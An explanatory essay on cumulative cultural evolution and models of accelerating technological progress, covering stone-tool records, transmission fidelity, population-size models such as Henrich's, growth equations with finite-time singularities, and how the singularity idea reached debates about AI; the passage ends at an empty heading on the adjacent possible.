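# Cultural evolution and synergy between innovations as models of accelerating technological progress

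## Cumulative culture, synergy and the kinds of acceleration

Cultural evolution is the change, over generations, in what people learn from one another, such as how to knap a stone or write a program. Anthropologists, biologists and economists model it partly to explain why technology now changes visibly within a decade, when for most of the past three million years toolmakers used much the same techniques as their distant ancestors.

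Early stone technology changed slowly. *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin* (Braun, Palcu Rolier and colleagues, 2025) describes sharp-edged stone tools from three layers at Namorotukunan in northern Kenya, which are 2.75, 2.58 and 2.44 million years old. Over those 300,000 years the region became drier and its climate less steady, but the toolmakers kept selecting particular kinds of rock and working them in a consistent way. The handaxe, a large stone flaked on both sides to give a long cutting edge, came later. It belongs to the Acheulean tradition, which lasted more than 1.5 million years.

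Handaxes did vary. Méndez-Quintas, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Random walks in handaxe knapping before 1.2 million years ago*, compared 64 handaxes from three deposits at two neighbouring Ethiopian sites. The tools have about 16 flake scars each in one deposit and about 40 in the other two. The variation shows no steady progress, and the researchers attribute it to local constraints and immediate needs. Stone tools are also an incomplete record, because wood and hide rot. Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, lists bone tools from 1.5 million years ago and wooden structures, digging sticks and spears from at least 400,000 years ago.

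Toolmaking did eventually become more complex. Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault counted the steps in toolmaking sequences across 3.3 million years, as reported in ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). Sequences took 1 to 6 steps until about 1.8 million years ago, no more than chimpanzees, inexperienced human knappers or random flaking can produce. They took 4 to 7 steps until about 600,000 years ago, and 5 to 18 after that. In a modern example from Boyd, Richerson and Henrich's *The cultural evolution of technology*, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every 18 months for almost half a century, which is roughly a hundredfold increase per decade.

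### How culture accumulates

Cumulative cultural evolution is the build-up of socially learned skills and knowledge over generations, beyond what one individual could invent alone. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, list four requirements: someone changes a behaviour or an artefact, others learn the change socially, the change improves performance, and the sequence repeats so that improvements follow one another. The psychologist Michael Tomasello popularised the comparison of this process to a ratchet, which turns in only one direction. Copying preserves an improvement so that the next one can start from it.

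The hunting bow of the Central Inuit shows what this can produce. The Canadian Arctic lacks the dense, elastic wood that a long bow needs, so the Inuit made short bows, which bend more sharply and break more easily. Their bowyers therefore made the limbs thin from front to back, wide near the centre and tapered towards the tips. They also curved the unstrung bow away from the archer to store more energy, and lashed a web of sinew along the back, where the wood is under tension. Other peoples glued the sinew on, but Boyd and his co-authors suggest that the available glues would probably have failed in the damp cold.

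Boyd and colleagues use the fate of Sir John Franklin's expedition to test whether a capable adult could work all this out alone. Ice trapped his ships for two winters in the 1840s, the second at King William Island, where the Inuit have lived for at least 700 years. The area is rich in game, yet every member of the expedition died of starvation or scurvy. The men lacked several hundred pages' worth of local knowledge, and it is hard to blame their deaths on a lack of intelligence or motive. However, this was an accident rather than a controlled experiment, and the men had two years to learn, not a lifetime.

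Copying lets people improve a working design through small changes instead of starting from scratch, which requires large ones. A small random change to a reasonably good design has about an even chance of improving it. A large change helps only if it happens to point towards the distant best design, and few do. Someone who inherits a working bow can therefore tinker with it and pass on the result.

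Humans may not be the only species with cumulative culture. Mesoudi and Thornton accept an experiment on homing pigeons as meeting all four requirements. Over five "generations", in which a naive bird replaced the more experienced member of a pair, the routes home became shorter than those of control birds. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* makes the stronger claim in its title, one previously made only about humans. The pigeons, however, refined a single trait towards a fixed optimum, the straight line home, whereas human technologies branch, incorporate parts of one another, change their function and create new needs.

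A cultural ratchet keeps the improvements people make, but if each generation adds one, the stock of improvements grows at a constant rate. Growth speeds up only if the existing stock raises the rate at which people add to it.

### Synergy between inventions

Innovations have synergy when their combined effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects. For two inventions a and b, this means V(a and b) > V(a) + V(b), where V is value. The word "synergy" covers several mechanisms, which affect the pace of progress differently.

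Two inventions can combine to form a new one. Medieval European ships steered with quarter rudders, large paddle-like blades mounted near the stern, usually on both sides. By the late 13th century, one rudder on a Mediterranean trading ship was 18 metres long and weighed 11,000 kilograms. The replacement, a single rudder hinged to the sternpost, came from the Baltic. Boyd and colleagues think shipbuilders there probably combined the fixed rudder of Norse trading ships with the iron hinges newly developed for castle and cathedral doors. A separate body of research models how such combinations multiply.

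Two inventions can also make each other more useful while remaining separate. Cars gave tyre makers a reason to explore new designs, and better tyres made cars more useful. The sternpost rudder again shows how slow this can be. It worked badly at first on the big ships of the Mediterranean, because it sat in the turbulent wake behind a rounded stern and produced less turning force than the old rudders had. Steering improved over the next several centuries as shipbuilders added masts whose sails could help turn the ship, straightened the sternpost to fit more hinges, and streamlined the stern so that water flowed smoothly past the blade.

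Writing is a third kind of invention, one that speeds up invention in general. A written description or a diagram can help a bowyer, a shipwright or a locksmith. *Context, Consequence, Coincidence, and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* argues that language made it easier to move from tinkering to engineering, first through oral tradition and then through written words and detailed diagrams. This is an interpretation of history, and the paper does not measure how much faster invention became.

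The word "synergy" entered evolutionary theory mainly through Peter Corning, who directs the Institute for the Study of Complex Systems and published the book *The Synergism Hypothesis* in 1983. Restating the hypothesis under the same title, Corning (2025) argues that natural selection has favoured many kinds of cooperative effects, and that these effects are largely responsible for the rise of complex organisms. *Synergistic Selection and the Self-Made Man*, from Extended Evolutionary Synthesis, gives the example of emperor penguins, which each cut their energy use by 20 to 50 per cent by huddling together through the Antarctic winter. The biologist John Maynard Smith called the process synergistic selection. Corning extended the idea to human societies, arguing that the advantages of cooperation give history a direction.

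Corning's definition of synergy is wider than the one above. *Climate Change Mitigation and Adaptation in the Land Use Sector* quotes it as the effects of things that "operate together", and counts effects that merely add up as one form of synergy. Not every biologist saw a need for his theory. In *Holistic Darwinism*, a review of Corning's book of the same name, Charlesworth (2006) wrote of the "perceived inadequacies" of standard evolutionary theory that Corning set out to overcome. Models of technology need the narrower idea that inventions help one another, so they don't require this dispute to be settled. Corning's hypothesis concerns why complexity evolved and gives no rate at which technology should grow.

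### A growth equation with three regimes

A single equation captures how strongly existing technology feeds the growth of technology:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the stock of technology, dA/dt is the amount people add per unit of time, k is a constant that sets the overall speed, and r measures the feedback. Dividing dA/dt by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(r−1). The kind of growth depends on whether this rate falls, stays level or rises as A grows.

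With r below 1 the growth rate falls. The stock still grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last. This would happen if the easy inventions came first, or if each generation had to spend more of its time learning what its predecessors knew. With r equal to 1 the growth rate is constant, so the stock grows exponentially. Each existing tool leads to improvements at the same pace, however many tools there are. With r above 1 the growth rate rises, which makes growth super-exponential. In this equation it is also hyperbolic, meaning that A reaches infinity at a finite date. Synergy is the obvious reason to expect r above 1. If new inventions came from pairs of old ones and a fixed share of pairs proved useful, additions would rise roughly with the square of the stock, and r would be 2.

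Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table sets k so that the first doubling takes 100 years in every case.

| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | A reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 years | 141 | 200 | 283 | 400 | never |
| 1 | 100 years | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | never |
| 1.1 | 100 years | 93 | 87 | 81 | 76 | after about 1,493 years |
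| 1.5 | 100 years | 71 | 50 | 35 | 25 | after about 341 years |
| 2 | 100 years | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.25 | after 200 years |

The growth in the row for 1.1 leads to a singularity, which plain exponential growth never does. The two are hard to tell apart over the first few doublings, and any real record of prehistoric technology is far too noisy to separate them.

In these terms, a one-time aid to invention, such as writing, raises k. If further aids keep appearing as the stock grows, their effect belongs in r.

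Technology (A) has no natural unit, so researchers use steps in a toolmaking sequence, patents, population or economic output as proxies. The choice of proxy affects r. If one measure is the square of another, an r of 2 on the first becomes 3 on the second, though both values stay above 1 and both measures reach infinity on the same date. A logarithmic measure has a larger effect, because it turns exponential growth into a straight line. Two researchers can therefore agree about every invention and its date but disagree about whether progress is accelerating.

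### What a finite-time singularity means

The date at which a growth equation reaches infinity is called its finite-time singularity. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted an equation of this kind to world population and put the date, Friday, 13 November 2026, in the title of their paper. Their curve is the case r = 2, and the economist Michael Kremer's later model of population and technology also leads to it. The curve seemed to fit the historical record well, but Sandberg notes in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that population has departed from it since about 1970.

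The curve could not hold all the way to the singularity, because people cannot have infinitely many children. Sergey Kapitza added a limit on human reproduction to the model, which removed the singularity and gave the curve an inflexion point around the year 2000 instead. A singularity of this sort means that the equation omits something that becomes decisive as the date approaches. Sandberg compares it with Newton's formula for gravity, which gives an infinite force at zero distance but works very well at the distances astronomers study.

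Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen drew the stricter conclusion that only exponential growth is plausible. They required that an equation for knowledge never reach infinity in finite time and never start from zero at a finite date in the past. Values of r above 1 break the first rule, and values below 1 break the second. As Sandberg objects, the argument asks too much by requiring one simple equation to hold for all time. An equation can describe several centuries well even if it fails afterwards.

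The reply limits the model's use for forecasting, though. In the last row of the table, technology has grown 32-fold after 194 years, and the equation fits infinitely many further doublings into the remaining six years. There is least reason to trust the curve where growth is most dramatic. The equation also doesn't show what comes next. In a model of city growth that Sandberg describes, cities with increasing returns run into resource limits before the singularity and then collapse, unless some innovation lifts the limits. Each such innovation delays the collapse for less time than the one before.

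### Three senses of a sudden change

People who call a change in technology "sudden" may mean that the growth rate rose. Suppose a society's technology grows by 2 per cent a year and the rate rises to 4 per cent. After one year the society is barely ahead of its old trend, and it takes about 36 years to reach twice the level it would otherwise have had, so people living at the time might not notice the change. Robin Hanson estimates that the world economy doubled every 909 years in the farming era and every 6.3 years in the industrial era, which is a far larger change of the same kind.

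Technology can also jump above its previous trend without a lasting change in its growth rate. If the same society, growing at 2 per cent a year, doubled its technology in a single year and then returned to 2 per cent, it would have made 35 years of progress in one. One powerful invention could cause such a jump without any lasting feedback.

Or one group may pull far ahead of the rest. World averages can hide this completely if the group is small. If the groups do not copy from each other and share the same k and r, the growth equation implies that a leader's proportional advantage shrinks when r is below 1, stays the same when r equals 1 and grows when r is above 1. With r = 2, a lead of 10 per cent becomes a lead of 100 per cent by the time the leader's technology has grown tenfold. Copying tends to narrow the lead, so the outcome also depends on how easily knowledge spreads between groups,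 which the equation leaves out.

Sandberg similarly distinguishes local change, in one entity or small group, from global change across the whole economy, and separately distinguishes fast change from slow. Evidence for one kind of change is poor evidence for another. For example, a rise in growth rates after 1800 doesn't show that any one inventor or firm advanced faster than the rest of the world.

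### How the idea reached debates about AI

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever faster technological progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In 1965 I. J. Good narrowed the idea from technology in general to machine intelligence. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay made "singularity" the common name. Vinge offered no equation, but compared the change with the arrival of humans, who can try out an action in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection can test it.

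Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, set out in 2001, holds that the products of one stage of an evolutionary process help to create the next, so progress is exponential. As a process becomes more effective, it also attracts more resources, and the exponential rate itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil argues that any single method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits and a new one replaces it. In his mathematical model, knowledge grows in proportion to itself, which is the case r = 1. He then adds computing resources that grow on a fixed exponential schedule, which makes growth faster than exponential but doesn't produce a singularity.

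Sandberg asks why the schedule should be fixed. If knowledge made the economy richer and people used the added wealth to buy more computers, the resources would depend on knowledge too, and the equation would behave as it does when r is above 1. Kurzweil, in a discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, found an exponent above 1 hard to justify on theoretical grounds. The dispute is about how strong this feedback is, which neither Sandberg nor Kurzweil had measured.

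Sandberg's survey lists nine meanings of "technological singularity". The main groups are accelerating change, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. He also includes literally infinite progress, but comments that few if any people find it plausible. Across the models, he finds that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth. He finds hardly any models of how an intelligence explosion would proceed.

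He is more critical of attempts to infer acceleration from lists of historical milestones. Theodore Modis collected evolutionary turning points from various sources and fitted an S-shaped curve to them that put the present about halfway along. Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the rate of major shifts was doubling every decade. Recent events leave more records and seem more important to the people who compile such lists, and a compiler who expects a singularity can easily choose events that lead up to one.

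## How accurate copying and large populations preserve and improve skills

A skill that people learn only from one another lasts as long as someone keeps copying it correctly. Transmission fidelity is the probability that a learner does so. Suppose that each potter trains one successor and that a failed apprenticeship ends the line. At a fidelity of 90 per cent, the skill lasts about 10 generations of potters on average. At 95 per cent it lasts about 20, and at 99 per cent about 100. The average is 1/(1 − f), where f is the fidelity, so halving the error rate doubles how long the skill lasts. An extra five percentage points matter far less when fidelity is low. Going from 50 to 55 per cent raises the average only from 2 generations to 2.2.

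A skill is easily lost when each person learns from only one teacher, even if the teachers are good, a point made in *One cultural parent makes no culture* (Enquist, Strimling and colleagues, 2010). In a population of constant size, the share of people who have the skill is then multiplied by the copying fidelity, f, each generation. If everyone has the skill at first and fidelity is 95 per cent, only 36 per cent have it after 20 generations, and fewer than 1 per cent after 100. If each learner instead has two randomly chosen teachers, either of whom may pass the skill on, a share p in one generation becomes 1 − (1 − fp)² in the next. The skill then settles at a stable share of (2f − 1)/f², which is 99 per cent of the population when f is 90 per cent and 56 per cent when f is 60 per cent. It still dies out if f is 50 per cent or less.

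### Fidelity and the ratchet

For a ratchet to work, a skill must also last long enough for someone to improve it. Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated survival and improvement together. Their imaginary group starts with two out of ten possible basic traits. At each step, the group invents another basic trait, combines two traits, modifies one or loses one. The four probabilities add up to 1, and more useful traits are less likely to be lost. They simulated ten groups at every setting, each for 5,000 events, then combined the number, complexity and usefulness of the surviving traits into one score.

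Taken separately, the loss rate explained 75 per cent of the variance in this score, the combination rate 30 per cent and the modification rate 10 per cent. The rate of wholly new invention had no significant effect. Culture accumulated only when the probability of loss was 0.5 or less, and much more accumulated at 0.4.

That threshold follows partly from the set-up. If every event is either a gain or a loss, traits accumulate when the probability of loss is below one half. At 0.4, for example, 5,000 events bring up to 3,000 gains and about 2,000 losses. Loss was also the most important of the four rates when Lewis and Laland varied them independently. However, their simulations don't model copying itself. They use the loss rate as a proxy for fidelity, based on earlier mathematical work in which a trait's lifetime rises exponentially with fidelity. Lewis and Laland also point out that no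 data existed on the fidelity of different kinds of social learning or of different species, so their threshold can't be converted into a level of accuracy that humans reached and chimpanzees did not.

Natural selection may rarely favour accurate copying. In the simulations of *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, which let brain size and social learning evolve together, social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions only if copying fidelity was above 85 per cent. The threshold rose to nearly 100 per cent when most of the population started out learning alone, although the researchers acknowledge that they set up the simulations to disadvantage social learning. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) proposes that many animals learn socially but few accumulate culture because the conditions for accurate copying to evolve may be stricter than those for copying in general.

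Experiments suggest that accurate copying matters less, at least for simple objects. In these experiments, participants form chains, and each person makes something, such as a paper aeroplane or a basket, after learning from those before them. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* discusses two studies, by Caldwell and Millen and by Zwirner and Thornton, in which the products improved even though people could learn only from finished examples. Teaching did help in the paper's own experiment, perhaps most with relatively advanced skills. The difficulty of the skill matters because an adult can work out much more about a paper aeroplane by looking at it than about a sinew-backed bow.

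People can preserve an improvement without understanding it. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of such experiments, describes chains of participants who improved their solutions by copying successful ones, without knowing why they worked. Boyd and colleagues give an example from Fiji, where taboos keep pregnant and breastfeeding women from eating marine species that carry dangerous toxins. The women share the taboos but give quite different explanations for them, and they seem to have learned the taboos from prestigious women in the community.

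Copying errors do not always cancel out, though. Boyd and colleagues describe an experiment by Tom Griffiths and his collaborators in which a participant studied 50 pairs of numbers, then saw the first number of 50 pairs and had to supply the second. The next person studied these answers, and so on down a chain of nine people. Some chains began with a straight line, some with a curve and some with random pairs. By the fifth person, every chain was producing a straight line. Inaccurate copying had replaced the original information with the pattern that people find easiest to learn. Few people would arrive at the design of a composite bow by falling back on what is easiest to learn, so its makers must have copied the details fairly well.

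Boyd and colleagues do not know whether people copy each other accurately enough to keep real technologies stable. Conformity may help, because one person's mistake is unlikely to spread if learners adopt whatever most people around them do.

### Why better retention does not by itself cause acceleration

Suppose that a society adds 10 skills per generation and loses 5 per cent of those it has. At first it loses few, because it has few to lose. When the stock reaches 200 skills, the society loses 10 per generation, as many as it gains, and growth stops. If S is the stock, c the number of new skills per generation and m the share that disappears, then:

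change in S per generation = c − mS

The stock levels off at c/m. Halving the loss rate doubles this level to 400 skills, but the stock still stops growing there. Even with no losses, it would grow by only 10 skills per generation.

Enquist, Ghirlanda and colleagues (2008), in *Why does human culture increase exponentially?*, reached a similar conclusion with models of creativity and transmission. They started from historical records in which the numbers of poems, musical works and scientific discoveries rise exponentially. Transmission cannot produce such a rise on its own. Existing culture must also make people more creative. In the simplest version, each generation invents a number of new skills proportional to the stock, at a rate g:

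change in S per generation = (g − m)S

A modest improvement in copying can greatly increase the rate at which a population's stock of skills grows. If invention adds 6 per cent to the stock each generation and losses remove 5 per cent, the stock grows by 1 per cent and doubles in about 70 generations. If better copying cuts losses to 2.5 per cent, the stock grows by 3.5 per cent and doubles in about 20 generations.

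That rise has a limit, because losses can't fall below zero. Once people lose nothing, the stock in this example grows by 6 per cent per generation. Better storage of knowledge can speed up progress for a while, but sustained acceleration requires g to keep rising with the stock.

Lewis and Laland's simulations also show that whether traits keep accumulating depends on how new ones arise. In simulations that assumed a larger culture has more events per unit of time and set the probability of loss at 0.4, the number of traits levelled off when the probabilities were 0.3 for new invention, 0.1 for combination and 0.2 for modification. It grew exponentially when they were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 respectively. This is probably because only ten basic traits exist, so new invention soon has little left to add. Combination and modification must then outpace loss on their own, and their combined probability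 exceeds 0.4 in the second case (0.5) but not in the first (0.3).

Existing skills can also raise the rate of invention by making people richer, even when they don't lead directly to new ideas. Better nets or a cleared field let people get more food with less work and spend the time they save on learning and experiments. Richer parents can support their children through a longer training. In this sense culture is a form of capital, which one generation builds and the next uses to produce more, including more knowledge. This would help to explain why a society such as Renaissance Italy flourished in several unrelated fields at once, since wealth can pay for both painting and engineering even though advances in painting don't solve engineering problems.

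Treating culture as capital also suggests why a society's knowledge might stop growing. If people invest in new knowledge only after meeting more basic needs, a poor society may create just enough to replace what it loses. A society that starts slightly richer could pass the point at which existing knowledge supports the creation of more, and then grow for a long time.

Natural selection can't favour copying when nobody has anything worth copying, so it is unclear how culture began. Enquist and colleagues suggest that individuals may have become more creative first, which gave later copiers something to learn.

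### Henrich's model and the critical population

Copying people at random does not improve a skill. In Alan Rogers's 1988 model, summarised by Boyd and colleagues, some individuals put effort into learning the best behaviour for their environment, and others avoid that effort by copying. Copiers do well while they are rare. As they become common, they more often copy one another's outdated behaviour after the environment has changed. They spread until their advantage disappears, leaving the population no better off than one without copiers. To gain from social learning, people need to choose when or whom to copy, or improve on what they copy.

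In Joseph Henrich's 2004 model, as described in Mesoudi's *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (2011), each of *N* people has some level of skill, and every member of the next generation tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, but a few do better than their teacher. The model draws each learner's result from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The peak lies a distance *a* below the teacher's skill, so *a* is the typical loss in copying. The parameter *b* sets how widely the results spread, and reflects the lucky errors and experiments that occasionally produce an improvement.

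Two properties of the Gumbel distribution give the result. Its average lies 0.577b above its peak, and the best of N draws lies, on average, b ln N above the average, where ln is the natural logarithm. The best person in the present generation is therefore b ln N above the present average. People who copy that person end up, on average, a lower and 0.577b higher. Adding these together gives:

change in average skill per generation = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

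Skill accumulates if the result is positive and decays if it is negative, even though everyone is still copying the best person available. The two effects balance at a critical population of e^(a/b − 0.577). This is about 620 people for a skill with a/b = 7 and about 1,670 for one with a/b = 8, because each extra unit of difficulty (a/b) multiplies the critical population by about 2.7. A shrinking population should therefore start to lose its hardest skills while it is still improving its easier ones.

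Population growth has diminishing returns because the effect of population size is logarithmic. Each doubling adds 0.69b to the change per generation, whether it brings 500 more people or 5 million. If a population stays constant above the critical size, its average skill improves by the same amount every generation. Improvement accelerates only if the population grows, which better technology may make possible.

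N is the number of people who can learn from one another, so ten villages of 100 people that never meet are ten populations of 100. The model also assumes that learners can identify the most skilled person and have access to them. Boyd and colleagues call the resulting process a "treadmill" because each generation must produce exceptional pupils just to maintain its level of skill.

### Tasmania and other lost technologies

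Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia after the last ice age. The Tasmanian toolkit gradually became simpler. Henrich argues that the isolated islanders had too few people to learn from, so skills that the larger connected population could have maintained began to decay.

The anthropologist Dwight Read challenged this in a 2006 paper on whether the Tasmanian case showed "maladaptive imitation or adequate technology", and Henrich replied the same year. If the islanders no longer needed the missing tools, a shorter list of tools is not evidence of failed copying. The model can't settle whether copying failed, because nobody can measure a or b for a skill that disappeared thousands of years ago. Some values put the critical population above the number of Tasmanians and predict decline, while others put it below and predict improvement.

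The Polar Inuit are a clearer case of harmful loss. They lost the kayak and the bow and arrow when an epidemic killed the few people who knew how to make them. Migrants from distant Baffin Island later brought the skills back, and the Polar Inuit took them up again, which suggests the skills had still been useful. This loss came from sudden deaths rather than generations of poor copying, and Boyd and colleagues compare it with genetic drift, the random loss of genes from small populations. The best bowyer in a community may be unsociable, may be a poor shot whom nobody wants to imitate, or may die unexpectedly, and a small community has fewer other experts who could pass on the skill.

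A population can lose much of its culture by chance even if its size never changes. Wakano, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving genealogies in cultural evolution*, modelled people who invent things at a constant rate, learn from randomly chosen companions, and are each replaced by a newborn when they die. A learner acquires everything the teacher knows. In a simulated population of 100, where a person learns from someone 1.3 times per average lifetime, the stock of traits climbs steadily and then collapses to almost nothing. Calculations from the model put the frequency of collapse at about once every 85 lifetimes. It happens when the last people with long-accumulated knowledge happen to die before anyone has learned from them.

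Wakano and colleagues acknowledge that real communities do not pass on knowledge all at once, but they think close apprenticeship in a traditional craft comes near to this. On this model, a sudden loss of technology is not by itself evidence of a fall in population or a break in social networks, though archaeologists often attribute such losses to one or the other.

### Tests of population size

Comparisons of recent societies give mixed results. In 2005, Mark Collard and colleagues found no relationship between population size and the diversity or complexity of hunter-gatherer toolkits, and Read's reanalysis of the same data found none either. Boyd and colleagues, who report both results, object that neither analysis measured contact between groups. Most of the societies lived in northern continental parts of the Americas, where contact was probably common. If people learned from their neighbours,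 the size of a single group is the wrong measure of N, the population size in Henrich's model.

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd studied islands instead, because islands have clearer boundaries. In 2010 they compared tools for fishing and gathering seafood from ten societies in Oceania with similar environments and a common cultural history. Societies with larger populations had more types of tool, and their tools were more complex on average. The regression of the number of tool types on population size, both on logarithmic scales, has a coefficient of 0.805 (p = 0.005). If this coefficient is standardised, as the p-value for ten cases suggests, population size accounts for about 65 per cent of the variation. Four of the five societies with little outside contact had fewer types of tool than expected for their population, and four of the five with more contact had more than expected, but the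 effect of contact was only marginally significant.

This is the best evidence for the hypothesis among the field comparisons that Boyd and colleagues discuss, but it rests on ten societies, and one of them, Hawaii, may be an outlier. Boyd is an author of both the study and the review that defends it. Better fishing tackle may also have allowed populations to grow, which would explain part of the correlation.

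In 2009, Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas applied the argument to an earlier period, linking the appearance of modern human behaviour in the Late Pleistocene to population size and contact between groups. Contact matters in such models because a group can relearn from its neighbours skills that it has lost by chance. This explanation is difficult to test because researchers have to infer both the size of the populations and the links between them.

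Maxime Derex and colleagues ran laboratory experiments on group size in 2013, and Derex and Boyd studied partly connected groups in 2016. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reviews this work and reports that accumulation was more likely in larger groups and in partly connected ones. A fully connected group gives each person the most people to learn from, but everyone may copy the same early success and stop exploring alternatives. Partly separate groups can develop different solutions and exchange them later. The experiments show that size and connection can affect accumulation, but not how much they affected it in prehistory.

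Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard and colleagues reviewed the archaeological and ethnographic evidence in 2016 and rejected population size as the explanation for past changes in cultural complexity. The evidence is often inconclusive, and some of it contradicts that explanation. More recent history doesn't fit a simple link with population size either, since Britain industrialised before China with far fewer people.

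Defenders of the hypothesis can reply, as Boyd and colleagues did about the American data, that the number of people in contact matters rather than the census population. This is a fair reading of Henrich's model, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because anyone can explain away a small group with complex tools by supposing that it had unrecorded neighbours. A convincing test would measure contact independently of the tools.

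Mesoudi's simulations suggest another reason for the mixed results. When learners copy the best form of each skill found anywhere in the previous generation, the maximum complexity rises with the logarithm of population size up to about 100 people and barely changes after that. If learners instead copy everything the most successful person does, complexity levels off at around 1,000 people. If they copy someone at random, population size has no effect. These figures depend on the assumption that each step has 100 possible solutions, so that beyond a certain population size someone has almost always found the best one. They are not estimates for real societies, but they show that size could matter for small groups and hardly at all for large ones, where learning time is the limit.

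### The rising cost of learning

Mathematics shows how much each generation has to learn before it can add anything. British children learn arithmetic, which Babylonian scholars had developed by about 2000 BC, at ages 5 to 7. They reach algebra at 11 to 14 and Newton's calculus at 16 to 18. Students don't learn measure theory, which dates from around 1900, until a master's degree, at 22 or later. Mesoudi found that British master's students in mathematics learn nothing more recent than about 1900.

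The economist Benjamin Jones found signs of the same burden among 294 Nobel prizewinners and notable inventors. The age at which they were most likely to make a major contribution rose from about 32 in 1900 to about 38 in 2000. Prizewinners also received their doctorates four years later on average. Productivity after the age of 40 declined similarly in both periods, so the productive years were lost at the start of the career. Jones attributes this change to longer training rather than longer lives.

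Mesoudi added this cost to Henrich's model by changing one term. The loss in copying is no longer a fixed amount but grows in proportion to the average skill, z, that people have to learn:

change in z per generation = −az + b(0.577 + ln N)

This version has the same form as the stock model with constant gains and proportional losses, and it levels off for the same reason. With Mesoudi's values of a = 0.2, b = 0.05 and N = 100, skill would rise by about 0.06 per generation forever in the original model, but would stop at about 1.3 in the new version. A population of 10,000, a hundred times larger, would raise that limit only to about 2.4.

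In a second model, each person has 1,000 units of effort for a lifetime and must learn skills in a fixed order. Copying a step takes 5 units and each attempt to invent a new one takes 10, and about half of the attempts to invent fail. The first generation has nobody to copy, so by a rough calculation a typical person makes 100 attempts and discovers about 50 steps. A typical person in the second generation uses 250 units to copy those steps and has enough effort left to discover about 37 more. The third generation adds about 28 and the fourth about 21. At 200 steps, copying would use all 1,000 units and leave none for invention.

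The choice of teacher also affects how useful accumulated knowledge is. In Mesoudi's simulations, people who copied the best form of each skill did better than people who copied everything from the most successful person, because even a brilliant teacher has some bad ideas. Mesoudi suggests Newton's alchemy as a possible example. This problem can get worse when invention is easier, because pupils of someone who makes several discoveries in a lifetime are more likely to copy poor ones along with good ones.

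Some innovations reduce the costs of copying and invention. Mesoudi also ran the model with high starting costs, 100 units for copying a step and 200 for an attempt at invention, and let both fall as culture accumulated. Complexity grew slowly at first, then rapidly, and finally levelled off. The rapid phase started earlier when invention costs fell than when copying costs fell by the same amount. Derek de Solla Price proposed a similar S-shaped curve for science. He found that the number of published papers or abstracts in a field generally doubles every 10 to 15 years, and argued that such exponential growth must eventually slow.

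The final plateau depends on the assumption that neither cost can fall below 1 unit. Without this minimum, learning would eventually take no effort and accumulation would continue without limit. Mesoudi's model therefore shows that a ceiling exists if learning always takes some effort, but it gives no estimate of where that ceiling lies for human knowledge.

Chemistry offers some evidence that discoveries can make later discoveries easier. The number of known chemical substances grew exponentially for about 200 years, and Joachim Schummer traced this to the field's own methods, not to more chemists or more money. When chemists found a new reaction, they could apply it to other classes of substance to create many new substances. Mesoudi is less confident that culture makes copying easier in the same regular way. For instance, the printing press made mathematics easier to learn, but it did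 not come out of fifteenth-century mathematics.

A better idea can also replace an old one instead of adding to what people must learn. Arabic numerals are both more useful and easier to learn than Roman ones, and schoolchildren no longer have to calculate in the Babylonian base-60 system. Good teaching also saves time. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit* explains that people who learn from poor copies must reinvent the missing parts, and that the time and effort this takes limit how much they can learn. More accurate copying therefore leaves people more time to invent, in addition to preventing losses.

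Specialisation further reduces how much each person must learn, because a driver can use an engine without knowing how to build one. Mesoudi's models leave this out by having everyone follow a single sequence of skills. Real knowledge has many branches, which a larger population can divide among more people, so population growth may still help after each individual has run out of learning time. But each specialist's branch also keeps growing. Jones's innovators started at older and older ages during a century in which science and engineering became much more specialised, so specialisation did not fully offset the growing amount each of them had to learn.

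## How inventions combine into further inventions

Many inventions combine earlier ones, as the sternpost rudder combined the fixed Norse rudder with the iron door hinge. In the simplest model of this process, every new invention comes from two existing ones, which makes the growth exponent r equal to 2. A society with 10 inventions has 45 possible pairs, one with 20 has 190 and one with 100 has 4,950. If every pair has the same small chance of producing something new each year, then, roughly:

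dM/dt = aM²

In the equation dM/dt = aM², M is the number of inventions and a is half the yearly chance that a given pair produces a new one. If a is 0.00001, a society that starts with 10 inventions makes about one more in its first thousand years. It takes 5,000 years to reach 20 inventions, then 2,500 years to reach 40 and 1,250 to reach 80. By year 9,990 it has 10,000 inventions and adds about 1,000 a year. Ten years later, M becomes infinite. Because a is constant, the acceleration comes entirely from the growing number of pairs.

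In the equation, the same pair can also go on producing inventions forever. If instead people can try each pair only once, and 2 per cent of pairs work, a society with 10 inventions has 45 pairs to try, which yield about one new invention. That invention opens 10 new pairs, which yield a fifth of an invention on average, and progress soon stops. A society with more than about 50 inventions avoids this outcome, because each new one opens at least 50 untried pairs and so leads, on average, to at least one more. Whether combination sustains itself can therefore depend on how many inventions a society already has.

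### The theory of the adjacent possible

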